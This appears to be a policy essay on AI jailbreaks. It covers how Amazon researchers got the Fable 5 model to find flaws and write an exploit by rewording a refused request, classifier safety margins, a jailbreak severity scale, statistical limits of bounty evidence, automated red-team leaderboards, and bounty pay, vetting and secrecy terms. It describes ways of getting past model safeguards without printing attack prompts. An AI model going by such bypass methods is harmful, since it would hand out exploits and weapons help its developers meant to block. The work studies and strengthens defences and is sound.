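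The comparison is also limited to the flaws in Amazon's report. Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted, which let them check the model's answers. But their experiment could not show whether a request to fix code would also lead Fable 5 to hard, undiscovered flaws that weaker models miss. Testing this would require giving Fable 5, Mythos 5 and several weaker models unfamiliar code with difficult flaws, asking each to fix it, and comparing the results. If Fable 5 did as well as Mythos 5, the jailbreak would be serious, however harmless the request sounded. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but does not describe such a test in its account of the episode.

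The two sides probably differed most in how they assessed the risk. The government, as far as its reasoning is known, treated the underlying model as the danger and any flaw in the safeguards as a way to reach it. Anthropic judged the flaw by what people had obtained through it. The government's approach is more cautious, but no developer could satisfy it, since every model has some narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models.

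Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that Amazon had found any way around the safeguards. Defenders ask models every day to find a bug, fix it and test the fix, and Fable 5 had done just that. She wrote that nobody could meaningfully "fix" the behavior, and that any attempt would make the model worse at defense. The Register's *Feds freaked over Fable 5* describes her as the only outside expert to have read the paper.

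She is right that the request was ordinary. Her conclusion that there was no bypass is less convincing, because Fable 5 refused to review the code and then revealed much the same information when the researchers reworded the request. That fits the usual meaning of a jailbreak, even if the refusal was a mistake. The Washington Examiner also quotes her as saying that people could turn the test scripts into proof-of-concept code, which shows that an attack works. Her blog post puts more emphasis on the scripts' defensive use.

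About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could review code in a similar way. The letter is good evidence of security experts' views on the policy but weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because by Moussouris's account her fellow signers had not read Amazon's report. The signers' argument is in tension with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 has the strongest hacking abilities of any model.

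### The safety margin

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic explained that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably safe, because classifiers sometimes misjudge requests. It calls these extra blocked requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

In July, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers were supposed to block, in four categories.

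| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can also find, scanning public systems | Block a large share, as a safety margin |
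| Benign | Fixing simple or known flaws, debugging, analyzing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak based on the margin, meaning the requests a developer blocks only as a precaution. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifier but reaches only requests in the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. For example, a developer that wanted to keep bread recipes secret might also block questions about toast, and tricking the model into discussing toast would be a minor jailbreak.

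Anthropic classified all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor. That seems right for most of what Amazon's researchers did, since Anthropic lists fixing known flaws as benign and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. The demonstration exploit is harder to classify as minor, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The model therefore appears to have produced something its classifiers should have stopped. Anthropic can reasonably reply that even Haiku 4.5 could write this exploit, but that concerns how much harm the exploit could do and doesn't show that it fell within the margin.

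The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, has tested both the old and new safeguards and agrees that they are extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. Anthropic does not give a success rate for variations on the technique, which would be a better measure of how well the fix works.

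Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this, and on 2 July she complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that defenders now had to use a weaker model for ordinary work. She wrote that most organizations that need help would never qualify for Mythos. Her other prediction, that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior, was at least partly wrong, since Anthropic did block it. The classifier did hinder defenders, but neither she nor Anthropic publicly measured by how much.

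Anthropic has since moved some way toward her position. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, every user may ask the model to find flaws in source code, a kind of request that Fable 5 had refused in Amazon's experiment. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for the new model, but said the model made fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

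During the dispute, Anthropic and the government had no shared way to express how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July. It covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | What earns a high score | What earns a low score |
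|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts | Nothing that existing tools can't provide |
| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | Many | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the technique into a real attack? | It works on the first or second try | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
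| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker learn the technique? | It is already public | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization measure different kinds of skill. A jailbreak that requires great expertise in prompting language models but gives a professional hacker a lot of help would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

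If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, or informational. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. CJS-1 to CJS-4 are low, medium, high and critical, and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one before.

Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point also stands for a multiple of the one below. A rough measure of risk is the harm an attack would do multiplied by its likelihood, and on a logarithmic scale multiplication becomes addition:

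$$\log(\text{harm} \times \text{likelihood}) = \log(\text{harm}) + \log(\text{likelihood}).$$

The first two axes roughly measure harm and the last two roughly measure likelihood, so a very dangerous but secret jailbreak can get the same total as a mild one that everybody knows about. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, scores of 4, 4, 1 and 1 add up to 10, and so do scores of 1, 1, 4 and 4. A developer would probably want to fix the dangerous jailbreak carefully before anyone else finds the method, and the mild one quickly.

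The total is provisional. The assessor may raise the level but not lower it, which prevents a developer from calculating a high score and then arguing for a lower one. Anthropic says the assessor may raise the level if, for example, the jailbreak led the model to a critical new flaw in widely used software, exploits something that will take a long time to fix, or is more dangerous in combination with other known jailbreaks.

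The rule has less effect on the scores that go into the total. A developer could play down a jailbreak by giving it a low score for capability gain, which depends on how its model compares with other tools. Anthropic and the government disagreed about that comparison in June. If Anthropic had applied the scale to Amazon's report, its own comparison with weaker models would have produced a capability gain of zero and a level of CJS-0. An official who suspected that the same method could find harder flaws would have scored it higher. The scale would make such a disagreement clearer, but settling it would still require the test on unfamiliar code.

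### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw was in Log4j, a logging tool built into a huge amount of software.

If a jailbreak had made an AI model find Log4Shell in December 2021 when no other tool could, an attacker would have gained a way into a vast number of systems. Anthropic would therefore rate the jailbreak's capability gain as high and give it a correspondingly severe level. A jailbreak that makes a present-day model find the same flaw has zero capability gain and is rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and anyone can read about it.

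This is a sensible way to measure how much one jailbreak adds to the danger, and it keeps developers from spending effort on jailbreaks that reveal common knowledge. But it makes a jailbreak's level depend on other companies' safeguards. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak protection, jailbreaks of Fable 5 become less severe, because attackers could use the competitor's model instead. The competitor could then say that jailbreaks of its own model are less severe because attackers could use Fable 5. Each developer would be right about how much its own model adds, even though attackers would have become much more capable.

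Anthropic's discoverability axis has a similar drawback. A jailbreak can score zero on it if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, but would get full marks if it were public. That is reasonable for deciding how fast to respond. If Anthropic ties rewards to the scale, though, it should leave this axis out, because a careful researcher's finding would score lower than one already circulating on a forum.

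### The HackerOne program and the months since

Alongside the scale, Anthropic opened a HackerOne program for reporting jailbreaks that unlock hacking help from Fable 5. Its standing bounty pays for universal jailbreaks on biological questions, so it would not have covered these. Anthropic also promised to create a team to watch its most important reporting channels around the clock, and to begin deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity.

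Anthropic's two posts about the program describe how the company would rate a jailbreak but do not mention reward amounts. Anthropic does not appear to have published any findings from the program.

The program would probably not have prevented the suspension, because Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest partners and had other ways to reach it. An independent researcher with a similar finding would gain more from the program, since a HackerOne report records when Anthropic learned of the jailbreak. The government would probably hear about a significant jailbreak too. As part of the agreement that accompanied Fable 5's return, Anthropic committed to notifying the government of such jailbreaks and to sharing the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them.

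Anthropic has also made it easier for defenders to get help without a jailbreak. It says its Cyber Verification Program now has three tiers of access that relax the hacking safeguards for vetted users, and that independent researchers and bug bounty hunters can apply for the first tier. The program could make jailbreak reports more useful, since people who only want to do ordinary security work will have less reason to look for ways around the classifiers.

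No other developer appears to have publicly adopted the severity scale, including the companies Anthropic named as partners in drafting it. Anthropic used the scale's terms in September, when it reported that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1". That is a weaker claim than the one it made about Fable 5 in June, because critical is the highest level and a universal jailbreak that was secret and hard to use could score below it.

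## What a bounty without a winner shows

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said that more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing had produced no universal jailbreak. The implied argument is that if skilled people try that long to win money and nobody succeeds, the safeguard must be hard to beat. OpenAI draws a similar conclusion from a wider set of tests. It says that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and bases this partly on "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation".

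One strength of the argument is that bounty participants, unlike a fixed set of test prompts, adapt when an attack fails, and the prize gives them a reason to keep going. The developer also doesn't have to show that nobody could ever get through. Anthropic worries mainly about a novice who would need dozens of good answers over weeks or months, and such a novice is unlikely to discover a method that experienced jailbreakers missed in hundreds of hours. But the novice could copy a published method, so the argument also depends on successful methods staying private or on the developer blocking them quickly.

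### What the hours can rule out

Suppose participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, one for every $h$ hours of work on average. The chance that they find none in $T$ hours is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-T/h}.$$

Suppose each hour of work has the same chance of finding a break. If a break took 100 hours to find on average, 1,000 hours of work would fail to find one only about once in 22,000 bounties. Under this assumption, a prize still unclaimed after 1,000 hours is excellent evidence that the safeguard takes more than a few days' work to break.

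An unclaimed bounty is much weaker evidence about longer average times to discovery. By convention, statisticians treat a value of $h$ as plausible if it would produce the observed result at least 5% of the time. Since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05, every average time above $T/3$ remains plausible. Equivalently, the 95% upper bound on the discovery rate is about $3/T$ per hour, which statisticians call the rule of three.

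A bounty with no winner after 1,000 hours of attempts therefore cannot rule out that a successful break takes about 333 hours on average, and one with no winner after 3,000 hours cannot rule out an average of about 1,000 hours. One person working full time would take about eight weeks to put in 333 hours. If the average is 333 hours and ten people each spend a 40-hour week on the problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - e^{-400/333}$, or about 70%.

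| Test | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | Lowest plausible average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2024 prototype, usual figure | 3,000 | 0 | 1,000 hours |
| Anthropic's 2024 prototype, central estimate | 4,720 | 0 | About 1,570 hours |
| Anthropic's public demo, February 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | About 780 hours |
| Probe and classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,736 | 0 that answered all eight questions | About 580 hours |
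| Claude Fable 5 before launch | 1,000 | 0 | About 333 hours |

For the demo, the calculation divides the hours of testing by 4.74 instead of 3, because one discovery is compatible with a somewhat higher rate. The estimated minimum for the average time needed to find a universal jailbreak is still higher for the demo's classifiers, which one team beat, than for Fable 5's, which nobody in the bounty beat. The older classifiers weren't necessarily stronger. Fable 5's true average could be far above 333 hours, but 1,000 hours of testing is too little to establish that.

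### Unequal hours and missing reports

The formula gives every hour equal weight, but participants differ widely in skill. In the February 2025 demo, only 339 of 13,960 people passed at least one question. Suppose 5% of the hours in a 1,000-hour bounty came from people who could find a universal jailbreak in 50 hours on average, and nobody else had any chance. The capable participants would put in a total of 50 hours, so 37% of such bounties would end without a winner. The developer could then truthfully announce 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, although a capable attacker would need an average of only 50.

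People also learn as they go, so ten hours from each of a hundred people are weaker evidence than a thousand hours from one person. Anthropic estimates that the people who passed every level of the demo needed about 50 hours on average. Active participants in the 2024 bounty averaged only about 26 hours, so many of them may have stopped before they had learned enough to succeed. Alternatively, participants may try their best ideas in the first few days and spend the rest of the time on variations, in which case the later hours add little evidence.

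The number of hours participants worked is uncertain. Across the 90% interval around Anthropic's estimate for 2024, the lowest plausible average time needed ranges from about 1,080 to 2,470 hours. If participants reported twice the hours they worked, these figures would halve.

Some participants may also keep what they find secret, perhaps to sell it or because they dislike the bounty's terms. If only half of those who found a universal jailbreak reported it, the minimum for a 1,000-hour bounty would fall from 333 hours to about 167. Anthropic can partly guard against this because it sees what participants type when they use the free access it provides, but it can't easily recognize the same person testing an idea from an ordinary account. Someone who wants to misuse a jailbreak has the strongest reason to keep it secret, so the unreported jailbreaks may include the most worrying ones.

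### Attackers with more time, money or automation

A bounty participant usually has a day job and a deadline, while a state or a well-funded criminal group can keep searching without one and automate much of the work. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), the Italian research institute AI4I used four families of automated attack to test the two models on 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of three AI judges rechecked every apparent success by majority vote. Both models resisted most attacks, and simple disguises almost always failed. Most of the successes came from attacks that revised themselves repeatedly, a process that is tedious for a person but easy to automate.

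These successes were answers to individual requests, so they don't count as universal jailbreaks. The requests also covered ten categories of harm, probably including several that Fable 5's special classifiers don't screen for. The study is better evidence about which methods work than about how well the model resists people trying to build weapons.

In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems". Expert red teamers have also found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, although bounty participants had found none that gave near-full answers to every question.

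### How long experts take

Expert teams have broken safeguards in far less time than the table suggests. UK AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The report compares two models released six months apart. An expert got the first to answer dangerous biological questions in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Getting the second to do so took more than seven hours and a new universal jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

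A single model can be much better protected against some harmful requests than others. Xander Davies of the institute said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across different companies' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Most jailbreak bounties cover biology, one of the areas companies defend most heavily, so an unclaimed prize is weak evidence of how the same model handles other requests.

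If everyone works at the same rate, an expert finding a universal jailbreak in seven hours is hard to reconcile with a bounty taking thousands. If some participants could find one in seven hours on average, 21 hours of their time would give a 95% chance of a winner. A bounty that has no winner after 1,000 hours of participants' time must therefore have either attracted very few people that skilled or set a much harder task.

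Both are likely. The institute's staff do this work full time, and they have sometimes had help that bounty participants lack. OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors, and OpenAI switched off some protections so staff could attack others separately. The institute did not name the two models in its report, so it is unclear whether the seven-hour result involved similar help. A real attacker would have none of these advantages but could spend far more than seven hours.

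The institute also found that its universal jailbreaks reliably extracted answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. That is less reassuring than Anthropic's test on Claude Opus 4, in which two attacks sharply reduced the model's accuracy. The quality of the jailbreaks may explain the difference. If so, a developer can't assume that an attacker who gets past the safeguards will get inaccurate answers.

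### How the test shapes the result

The developer running a bounty decides what counts as winning, and a small change in the rules can determine whether anyone wins. One participant would have beaten Anthropic's newest biological classifiers if getting answers to six of the eight questions had been enough. A single very hard question can also prevent a win.

Graders make mistakes, and a developer has more reason to recheck an entry that appears to win the top prize than the hundreds that fail. Grading errors are therefore more likely to make the developer miss a universal jailbreak than credit a false one, unless it also rechecks near misses, as Anthropic did for two participants in its demo.

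Other benchmarks show how much results depend on the grader. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tried known jailbreaks on eight open-weight models, using 264 prompts in 11 categories of harm. Overall, the jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Those models may have been robust, failed to understand the disguised requests, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. Errors by the AI judges, which tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, may also have contributed.

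A bounty's result also applies only to the product and the kind of help tested. OpenAI ran its GPT-5.5 bounty only in Codex Desktop and only on biology. In separate tests of the same model, the UK institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking, according to The Decoder. It worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agent tasks. An unclaimed prize in the biology bounty would not have shown whether this weakness existed.

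Developers often change their safeguards after a test. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's protections several times after the institute's discovery, but the institute could not verify the final version. Anthropic's 1,000 bounty hours on Fable 5 tested the system as it was before the company added the classifier that allowed the model to return in July. The new classifier blocks more requests, so it probably didn't make the model easier to jailbreak.

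Repeated testing can make a safeguard look stronger than it is if the developer publishes only a round that ended without a winner. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 500 hours to find on average, and a developer runs 1,000-hour rounds, fixing whatever participants find before starting the next one. If the fixes block the reported methods without making new ones harder to find, each round has about a 14% chance of ending without a winner, and the chance that at least one of five rounds does so is about 52%. Fixes probably do make new methods harder to find, which reduces the problem, but readers can judge this only if developers publish every round.

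### An independent test of four models

FAR.AI, which has also tested Anthropic's classifiers, launched its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It tested four companies' models with the same attacks, so the results don't depend on who each company's bounty attracted.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 simple jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. They randomly combined these into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500. The questions covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Each of these five subjects had 72 questions, half technical and half plainly harmful.

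Timm and colleagues screened the attacks in stages because testing every attack on every question would have cost too much. An attack had to work on at least half of eight questions in a subject, then on at least half of 24 others. Attacks that passed both stages were tested on all 72 questions, and those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks for that subject. AI graders checked whether each answer complied with the request, addressed it, and contained at least half of the harmful details in a rubric.

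| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The 75% threshold measures something different from Anthropic's requirement that a jailbreak answer all eight questions. If a method works on any given question 80% of the time and gets one attempt per question, it would answer all eight only about 17% of the time, but it would answer at least 75% of 72 questions almost 90% of the time. It would therefore usually count as universal under FAR.AI's test but not under Anthropic's.

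The cost estimates assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's software. The attacker tries each method on eight questions, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the remaining methods on about a hundred more questions until one proves reliable. Skipping the eight-question test would cost the attacker much more, for example $719 instead of $102 for a chemical jailbreak of Grok 4.5.

For the two models that withstood every attack, Timm and colleagues applied the rule of three to attacks instead of hours. A thousand failures can't rule out a success rate of about one in 333, and multiplying 333 by the cost of testing each attack gives the $14,200 minimum. The minimum is the same for both models, so it can't show which is stronger. Changing the assumptions changed the dollar figures, but Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol always ranked as the hardest to break.

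The $14,200 applies only to this kind of search. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies because running them on thousands of combinations would cost too much, but acknowledged that they can be especially effective against the strongest models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that someone has found a universal jailbreak that makes GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

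Five FAR.AI staff members labeled 600 answers by hand and found that the organization's grader had wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless answers but missed 23.6% of the genuine jailbreaks. In biology it missed a third. If those misses were random, a jailbreak that worked on every biological question would score about 67% on average and fail the 75% test. This may partly explain why the random search found no universal biological jailbreak in any of the four models. It can't be the whole explanation, because ten expert-built attacks passed the same test on the earlier Grok 4.3.

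The gap between the companies is very large, so the grader's mistakes are unlikely to explain it. But the labeled sample contained no genuine jailbreaks of Claude or GPT models, so FAR.AI could not measure how often its grader would miss one. FAR.AI also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. It cites recent research suggesting that jailbreaks reduce accuracy less as models become more capable.

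### Why the gap does not show that bounties work

Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models withstood FAR.AI's attacks, both pay for universal biological jailbreaks. Google, whose Gemini model did not, excludes jailbreaks from its public rewards. But four models are far too few to separate the effect of a bounty from everything else their developers did.

Anthropic and OpenAI also spent more than a year building several layers of protection, which Timm and colleagues consider the likely reason for the companies' strong results. Both companies worked with government testers and professional red teams, and OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. The UK institute similarly concluded that, for the systems it tested, the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the developer's effort and resources. It found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and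 its resistance to attack ($R^2 = 0.097$ on data from a Gray Swan contest).

Bounties are part of that effort, and Anthropic has used their results to retrain its classifiers. Strong safeguards may also lead companies to offer bounties. A company has little to gain from paying people to find universal jailbreaks in a model that can be jailbroken for $58, so it will probably invest in safeguards first and open a bounty once they are worth testing. Companies with bounties would then tend to have stronger safeguards even if the bounties did nothing to improve them.

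The results for individual subjects don't support a simple link either. The random search found no gap in biology, the subject on which both companies' standing bounties concentrate. The gap appeared in the other subjects, including explosives, for which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced a jailbreak bounty. Lessons from the biology bounties may have helped in those subjects, since the same kind of classifier can protect all of them. To measure that contribution, a developer would have to test how hard its safeguards were to break before and after it trained on the bounty reports, using attackers who did not take part in the bounty.

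## Pay, access, secrecy and legal protection for participants

An unclaimed prize is better evidence that a safeguard works if the most capable jailbreakers competed for it, and whether they compete depends partly on the terms. For biological jailbreaks, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who may take part, pay mainly for complete success, and require participants to keep their findings secret. Someone who finds a jailbreak outside these programs has weaker legal protection and often no good way to report it.

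### What jailbreaks pay compared with software flaws

OpenAI offers more for the worst flaws in its software than for the worst jailbreaks. Its top security reward rose from $20,000 to $100,000, according to its *Security on the path to AGI*. Bonuses can now bring the total to $172,000, more than three times what the company pays for a universal biological jailbreak.

| Who pays | Finding | Top reward |
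|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Exceptional critical software flaw | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI | Universal biological jailbreak | $50,000 |
| Anthropic | Universal biological jailbreak | $35,000 |
| OpenAI | Other critical flaw in a core product | $30,000 before bonuses |
| Google | Hijacked agent in a flagship product | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI | Hijacked agent, under the safety bounty | $7,500 |
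| 0DIN | Restricted content from another company's model | Usually up to $1,000 |
| Anthropic | Jailbreak that unlocks hacking help | Nothing |

The first two rows exaggerate the gap in rewards, because few software flaws are exceptional. Someone who finds an ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT starts from a lower maximum reward than someone who finds a universal jailbreak.

OpenAI also has commercial reasons to pay more for software flaws. A stolen customer database would hurt the company directly, and fixing the flaw usually ends the problem. Developers can rarely fix a jailbreak completely, and most of the harm from a biological jailbreak would fall on people with no connection to the company. A developer that sets rewards according to its own losses will therefore pay less for jailbreaks than would be best for the public.

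The two OpenAI programs differ even more in how they treat lesser findings. The security program has reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws, and Pogorelec reported that OpenAI has more than quadrupled the midpoints of those ranges on average. The security program also pays a higher multiple for well-documented reports and gives regular contributors bigger bonuses through a five-tier loyalty program. OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports it had not yet paid for, and paid the difference on those it had paid for in the previous 30 days. In the biological program, OpenAI names one price and decides all other rewards at its discretion.

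### What an attempt is worth

Suppose a tester thinks she has a 5% chance of winning OpenAI's $50,000 and expects to spend 200 hours trying. Her average return is

$$\frac{0.05 \times \$50{,}000}{200} = \$12.50 \text{ an hour}.$$

With the same odds and hours, the $172,000 security reward would be worth $43 an hour. To average $100 an hour from the biological bounty, she would need a 40% chance of winning. Ten attempts at 5% odds would take about a year of full-time work and leave her with a 60% chance of earning nothing ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$).

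Anthropic's estimate of $520 an hour applies only to people who succeed. These bounties probably appeal most to people who already have an idea they expect to work, or who enjoy the search enough to do it for little money.

Rewards for partial success can matter more than the top prize. If the same tester had a 5% chance of winning $35,000 and a further 25% chance of winning $5,000 for a partial success, she would average $15 an hour, more than she would from the larger prize alone. These odds are invented, but Anthropic's sliding scale does pay smaller amounts for partial success.

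A prize that goes only to the first winner lowers the average further. OpenAI used this rule in its GPT-5.5 round and announced no winner. As a result, someone who applied in June, two months after the round opened, could not tell from public information whether the main prize was still available.

Developers also benefit from attempts that fail. They can train classifiers on them, and they can cite the hours spent as evidence that a safeguard is strong, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5. At $25 an hour, 1,000 hours of testing would cost $25,000, less than Anthropic's reward for one universal jailbreak. Some participants would exaggerate their hours, but a developer that provides the access can check its logs. Hourly pay would also give people a reason to document what didn't work, which a developer needs to know to judge how thorough the search was.

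### Who decides whether an entry has won

Participants also have to trust the developer's grading. Anthropic decides whether a jailbreak has revealed enough harmful information based on its "sole criteria and discretion". Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training program MATS, and Adam Gleave, chief executive of FAR.AI, argue in AI Frontiers that developers have an incentive to grade harshly because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also report complaints on the forum Hacker News that participants in the GPT-5.5 bounty had no recourse if OpenAI rejected an entry.

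One proposed remedy is a public rubric detailed enough for a specialist to apply, with an independent expert to hear appeals. If a developer's leaders overruled the expert, the decision would appear in published statistics.

A weapon builder could learn from a detailed biology rubric which parts of an answer matter. A developer could reduce that risk by publishing only the kinds of detail it requires. In the bread example, it could say that an answer must give quantities, the order of the steps and an oven temperature, without giving the numbers. Appeals are easier to arrange because an expert can hear them in private. The UK AI Security Institute's staff did this for Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest.

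### What else a finder could do

A finder who dislikes the terms can sell to 0DIN, post the jailbreak online or look for a criminal buyer. There is some criminal demand for jailbreaks. AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. It gives no price for a universal biological jailbreak, so it is hard to know whether a $50,000 reward matches what criminals would pay. It probably doesn't have to, because most people who could win the bounty would presumably not sell to terrorists at any price.

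Posting a finding on X is a more realistic alternative to claiming a bounty. It pays nothing but brings immediate credit, which can lead to jobs and consulting work. Under Anthropic's terms, participants may say that they were selected for the program but may not reveal anything else about it without permission, which appears to bar them from saying that they won. A software researcher who can publish a flaw after it is fixed gets both money and reputation, so the same reward is worth more to her.

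Participants can't publish their own jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent, but Anthropic reserves the right to use, share or publish everything they submit, indefinitely and "without further obligation" to them.

### Who gets in

The strongest reason to vet participants is that both the secret questions and good answers to them are dangerous. Anthropic's public demo in 2025 showed that a company can run an open contest on chemical weapons, but some of the strangers who entered got detailed answers.

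Vetting also lets the developer control who tests its claims. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, collected the experiences of people who test AI models independently. They reported a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its research programs, while applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing. This evidence comes from informal conversations before either company had opened a biological bounty, so it may not describe the current programs. But under OpenAI's GPT-5.5 terms, people who were not accepted at first could still get in later without reapplying, which saved them effort but also meant they might wait months without a clear refusal.

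OpenAI asks applicants for their affiliation. A developer that relies heavily on affiliation could reject people like the Melbourne lawyer who did best on Gray Swan's original Arena. It could also miss attacks that depend on unusual knowledge. Longpre and colleagues note that outside researchers have found weaknesses involving languages with little training data, and a small group of well-connected English speakers would be less likely to look for these.

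Experience is a more relevant criterion, but people usually gain it by jailbreaking models, which developers' ordinary terms forbid. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced other people's work. A suspended researcher can lose hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and the company may also block the credit card and email address needed to open a new account.

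A beginner can practice legally on models that anyone can download. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers favored Meta's Llama models partly for this reason. But a downloaded model usually runs without the classifiers that make Claude or ChatGPT hard to break, and those classifiers are the main obstacle in these bounties, so it offers little practice for them.

### Reporting without joining

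A developer can restrict who takes part in a bounty and still accept reports from anyone. Participants need secret questions and free access to the model, but someone who already has a jailbreak needs only a secure place to send it. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, from the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends an easily found web form that accepts anonymous reports. The advice is for ordinary software, but it would suit biological jailbreaks well, because someone who has just obtained weapons instructions may be reluctant to give their name.

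Few developers offer anything like this. Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and emailed it to the safety address at xAI, the developer of Grok. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's feedback buttons, which the company suggests using for content problems. They could mark an answer as offensive or unsafe but could not describe the method that produced it. Google did not acknowledge the report and gave them no way to track it. A separate form for legal complaints came with a warning that submitting it did not guarantee any action.

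An open form would attract many worthless reports that staff would have to read. Developers could reduce this work by requiring a link to the conversation, which would immediately show staff whether the model had given a dangerous answer. They would not have to pay for these reports. Anthropic lets anyone submit jailbreaks that unlock hacking help, without payment, and nothing obvious prevents it from doing the same for biology.

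### Secrecy

OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement with participants in its biological bounty covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Google, by contrast, tells researchers "we buy bugs, not silence". To earn a reward, they must give Google time to fix a flaw before publishing it, but Google does not otherwise try to control what they publish, and its staff often comment on drafts. These terms are much better for researchers, but Google does not pay for jailbreaks, so it has not had to decide whether to let a paid researcher publish a working method for getting weapons advice.

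There is a strong case for keeping a dangerous jailbreak method secret, because it may still work after a developer has tried to block it. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, found that fixes for machine-learning flaws often solve only part of the problem, at considerable cost or with a loss of performance. The method may also work on another company's model, as many attacks from the Arena did.

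However, the agreements cover much more than dangerous methods. OpenAI's covers communications, so a participant who believes the company wrongly rejected her entry apparently can't say so in public. When a developer announces that nobody found a universal jailbreak, the people best placed to dispute this may have agreed not to. AI Frontiers also points out that neither company clearly allows a participant to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

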